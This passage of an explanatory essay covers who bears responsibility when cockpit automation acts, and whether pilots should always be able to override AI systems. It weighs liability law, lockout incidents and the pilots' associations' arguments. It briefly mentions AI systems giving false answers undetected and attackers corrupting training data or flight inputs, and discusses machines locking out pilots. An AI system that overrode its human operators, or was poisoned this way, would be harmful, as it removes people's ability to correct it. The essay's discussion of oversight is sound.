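EASA limits the finding to current cockpit designs. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they plan, so nobody could assess how well those systems would work. The study did not establish whether one pilot with a future AI co-pilot would be as safe as two pilots, so the finding is too narrow to justify a ban on AI co-pilots.

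EASA now wants new cockpit technology, such as alertness and incapacitation monitors, to be shown to work on flights with two pilots before the agency considers smaller crews. This sequence makes sense because a second pilot can notice when a monitor has missed something.

### Who answers when the machine acts?

Giving the pilot both authority and responsibility works well as long as he can stop what the machine is doing. If he can't, he may have to answer for something the machine was authorized to do, even though he would have prevented it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because he absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

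Compensation for passengers is the easiest part to settle. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline liable, without proof of fault, for deaths and injuries in an accident, up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a little over $200,000) per passenger. Above that amount, the airline can avoid paying only if it proves that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. If it pays, it can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Families therefore don't have to find out whether the pilot or the machine was in control, but who was in control may determine whether the pilot loses his licence or faces prosecution.

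A fit pilot who leaves an emergency landing system engaged, as the King Air crew did, can cancel it at any time. Leaving it on is therefore his decision, and he keeps both his authority and his responsibility. Section 91.9 of the US rules requires him to obey the flight manual, which restricts Garmin's system to cases of pilot incapacitation. Section 91.3 lets him break that rule in an emergency, but only as far as the emergency requires. A sudden loss of cabin pressure in icing cloud above mountains would probably qualify. He would find it harder to rely on the exception once the aircraft was in clear air and low enough for him to breathe normally.

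If the system then landed badly, the pilot should answer for his decision to leave it on, judged by what he knew at the time. The manufacturer should answer if the system failed to perform as certified. But a fit pilot who relies on Emergency Autoland accepts some extra risk from its relaxed certification, and he can't fairly blame the manufacturer for a weakness that the certification allowed.

When the machine locks a pilot out, he can no longer exercise the authority that section 91.3 still gives him. He shouldn't have to answer for what the aircraft does next, any more than the captain of Qantas 72 should answer for the two seconds when his stick had no effect. He remains responsible for what he did beforehand, and heavily so if he was trying to crash. If he was fit and the machine was wrong, the responsibility belongs to those who gave it the power to lock him out, including the manufacturer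 that designed the lockout and the airline that chose to use it.

Passengers might be able to sue that manufacturer, but the rules on command name no one to take the pilot's place. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses a similar problem for cars. It generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself, and makes a company answerable instead. If the car signals the person to take over, the protection lasts through a transition period. A similar aviation law would have to state when a pilot's responsibility stops and when it resumes. Defining when it resumes would be difficult, since a pilot may miss the message that returns control to him.

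Responsibility is even harder to assign when the pilot has an override but little time to realise he needs it, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. If most ordinary pilots don't use the override in time when taken by surprise in a simulator, the manufacturer shouldn't be able to cite the override as proof that the pilot could have prevented a crash.

### Should a human always be able to override?

ECA and IFALPA, the pilots' associations, argue that as long as pilots are accountable for the outcome of decisions made with AI, they must keep a matching degree of control. This is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on pilots being better than machines. Even a pilot who makes more mistakes than the software can fairly object to being blamed for a decision he couldn't change.

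The associations add that unclear liability could distort pilots' choices. A pilot might judge that following the machine's plan carries a 70% risk of damaging the aircraft, and overriding it a 30% risk. If he answers only for damage that follows an override, he can protect himself from blame by deferring to the machine, although this more than doubles the risk of damage. He has less reason to defer when the wrong choice could kill him, but many bad decisions lead only to a burst tyre or an inquiry.

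The associations argue that a permanent override protects against errors that nobody foresaw. Outside the conditions it was designed for, an AI system may stop responding or give a false answer without any sign that it is false. An attacker could also corrupt its training data or the inputs it receives in flight. The associations want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what the system showed the pilot, which would also make it easier to decide who was at fault.

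Developers can reply that the argument from accountability supports either giving the pilot legal control or relieving him of legal responsibility for what he can't control. They can add that a pilot's power to override the AI protects the aircraft only if he is fit, means well and has time to use it.

The case for delegating authority to a machine starts with emergencies in which no person can exercise it, such as when a lone pilot is unconscious. The F-16's ground collision system has saved pilots who would otherwise have had final authority over an aircraft they couldn't fly. Delegation still relies on human judgement, because designers and regulators decide in advance when the machine may act. They have time to test that decision, which can make it better than one left to a frightened person with five seconds to decide.

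Pilots can answer that the people who decide in advance can't see the emergency, and may never have considered one like US Airways flight 1549's landing on the Hudson. A designer who makes a mistake also isn't on board the aircraft. Delegation depends on the machine recognising when the pilot can't fly, and current equipment does this less well than a colleague.

The two sides are closer than they appear, because a machine can act without being asked and still let the pilot cancel. Auto GCAS and Emergency Autoland both work this way. They meet the demand that the pilot always be able to override the machine, but not the associations' further demand that the pilot start every action. Many developers don't want their products to have even that much authority. According to Ryan, the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, which demonstrated an AI decision aid at EASA's conference in September 2026,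 says the pilot remains the decision-maker.

The remaining dispute is about a conscious pilot who resists the machine, and who may be malicious or may be right that the machine is faulty. Developers who want to remove the pilot's override need to show that their machine is right in the rare cases where a determined pilot disagrees with it, not just that it usually flies better than a pilot. They also need to name who will answer for the outcome when it is wrong.
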